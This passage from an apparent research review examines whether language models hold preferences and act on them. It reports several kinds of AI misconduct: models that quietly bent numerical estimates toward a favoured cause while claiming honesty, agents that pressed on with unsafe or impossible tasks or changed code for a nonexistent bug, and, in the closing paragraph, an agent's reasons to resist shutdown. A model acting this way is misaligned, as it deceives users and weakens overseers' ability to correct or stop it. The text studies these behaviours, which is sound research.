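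Several simple explanations for the null result don't fit the evidence. The judges could detect differences in quality, and the models could produce them. Urging had easily improved the models' ordinary work, and their work for preferred outcomes was no better than that ordinary work, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility didn't lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The chance to save a thousand lives didn't produce better work than a contest with no prize.

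The results therefore rule out a large, general effect of these preferences on these tasks. Zhou and Ackerman go a little further, concluding that preferences found this way are not "desires" like those of animals, so an undesirable preference of this kind is not necessarily a safety concern. They acknowledge that other preferences might affect behaviour, that models might act differently in other settings, and that they couldn't afford to test the most advanced models.

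### What the null result leaves open

A model might not believe the offer. It has no evidence that the sponsor exists, and its training data may include thousands of invented contests. The experiment with harmful outcomes shows that the sentence about funding affected the models' work, which got worse when the money would go to something harmful. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a description of something harmful could make a model's writing worse even if the model didn't believe the offer. A better test would give the model some reason to believe it, such as the results of earlier prizes.

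Another possibility is that even the less preferred outcomes were worth the extra effort. Suppose that extra effort raises a model's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but the effort itself lowers its utility by 1 unit. The effort is then worthwhile for any outcome more than 10 units better than nothing happening. If saving one life is worth 20 units and saving a thousand is worth 200, the model should make the same effort for both. The fitted utilities can't settle this, because their zero point is arbitrary. They show which outcomes a model ranks higher, but not which ones it prefers to nothing happening.

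This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the models didn't work harder for a good prize than for no prize. If it were, they should also have done worse work for the policies they ranked lowest, which included a total ban on abortion, but the effect of a larger utility gap was no clearer for policies than for the other kinds of outcome.

The prompts may also have discouraged the models from responding to the prize. They included an instruction to focus only on the essay or other task, and the sentence about funding came before the task, while the urging came at the end.

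Some 2026 results do suggest that models act on their preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate hard-to-check quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's typical estimate without a bet, so an unbiased model should have favoured the good cause about half the time.

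Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers that favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and repeatedly revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. Some Qwen models openly said they were aiming for the good cause.

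The difference in results can't be entirely due to the models, because both studies tested Kimi K2.5. One likely reason is that a model in the bet can see exactly which answers will help the good cause, while in the writing contests it could only improve its chances by doing better work. The bet also involved causes labelled "good" and "bad", while the contests relied on each model's particular ranking of things like nationalities. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which similarly found that models' preferences showed up in their advice about donations but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks.

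In a small follow-up experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort more directly. They told agents to send money to various recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each agent gave up. All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. This is closer to working for a preferred outcome, but the researchers call the experiment exploratory and don't assume that a model pursues the same values in every setting.

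*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also compared models' answers with their actions. It fitted preferences to the answers and used those preferences to predict the models' actions in the final round of several games, when players had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive.

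### How much of its ability does a model use?

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of ability − random score).

A model that does as well as its abilities allow gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0.

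Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are 9, 8, 6 and 5 centimetres high. A random pair averages 14 centimetres. If the model can measure blocks accurately, full use of its ability would produce a tower of 17. If its towers actually average 16, then

GD = (16 − 14) ÷ (17 − 14) = 0.67.

A less able model can be more goal-directed. If the model were worse at measuring, so that even its best efforts averaged only 16.5, the same towers would give it a score of 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8.

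To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested each skill separately. In the tower task, a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error. The researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded how far off it was. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or to build them while random events disrupted its actions.

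The models dated from early 2025 or earlier. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, but then went on to build poor towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

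The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still fell well short of what it could have done. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that encouragement had mixed effects on models of a similar age, but telling them that a task was meaningless reliably made their work worse. Those models also tended to do better at tasks they said they were motivated to do, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. That could be because they reported more motivation for tasks they were good at.

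Everitt and colleagues measured only how well a model pursued the goal in its prompt. Developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either aim would discourage repeated measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model had a weak goal or several competing goals.

### Agents that pursue their tasks too far

More recent studies measure different things, and many find agents doing too much. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks that were unsafe, impossible or unclear. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue anyway in 80.8% of cases. They often failed to finish, particularly the smaller models, which lacked the skill to do what they intended.

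*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes agents that received a report of a nonexistent bug, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 61.5% of the time with little reasoning and 65.8% with the most, a difference small enough to be chance. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect. The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is also evidence that agents can pursue a task very persistently.

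These findings are consistent with the block-building results, because an agent can be careless about checking and still be determined to produce something. An agent that checked more carefully would be more likely to notice that the bug wasn't there.

### Is the goal the model's own?

A chess engine's scores reward winning in every game it plays, whereas a language model will try to win or lose at chess depending on what it is asked to do. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) shows the same flexibility in agents that build statistical models. Agents that had to improve a particular measure of accuracy got clearly different results on it from agents working on another measure.

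We could still say that such an agent has a single utility function, which gives a high score to any history in which it follows its instructions. Unlike Rohin Shah's recipe for the twitching robot, this claim makes predictions that could be wrong. It predicts that the agent will switch goals when its instructions change, and the agents mostly do. But it also predicts that nothing else will affect their choices. The models that adjusted their estimates for a good cause are a counterexample, because they had clear instructions to be accurate.

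A language model's behaviour on one task may not reveal its preferences, just as a lawyer's argument for a client doesn't reveal the lawyer's opinion. Betley and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed only the consequences of the answer, so any consistent difference had to come from something other than the assigned task. Their results are some evidence that the model has preferences of its own, at least in those settings.

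*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let people and models choose what to learn next. Most of the models were more likely than people to choose easy goals and to repeat their last choice. Most also favoured the first goal on the list, which people didn't. That preference depends on the order of the list, so it's a poor candidate for a goal that would stay the same across situations.

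An assigned goal can still give an agent a reason to resist being switched off while the task lasts. Suppose an agent must finish a report by midnight and learns that someone plans to switch it off at eleven. It could have the same kind of reason to interfere as a paperclip maximiser, even if it cares about the report only because someone asked for it. Unlike the maximiser, it would lose that reason once it finished the report or the user cancelled the task, if it was trying to follow its current instructions. An agent that was trying to finish the report whether or not anyone still wanted it would have a reason to stop the user from cancelling.
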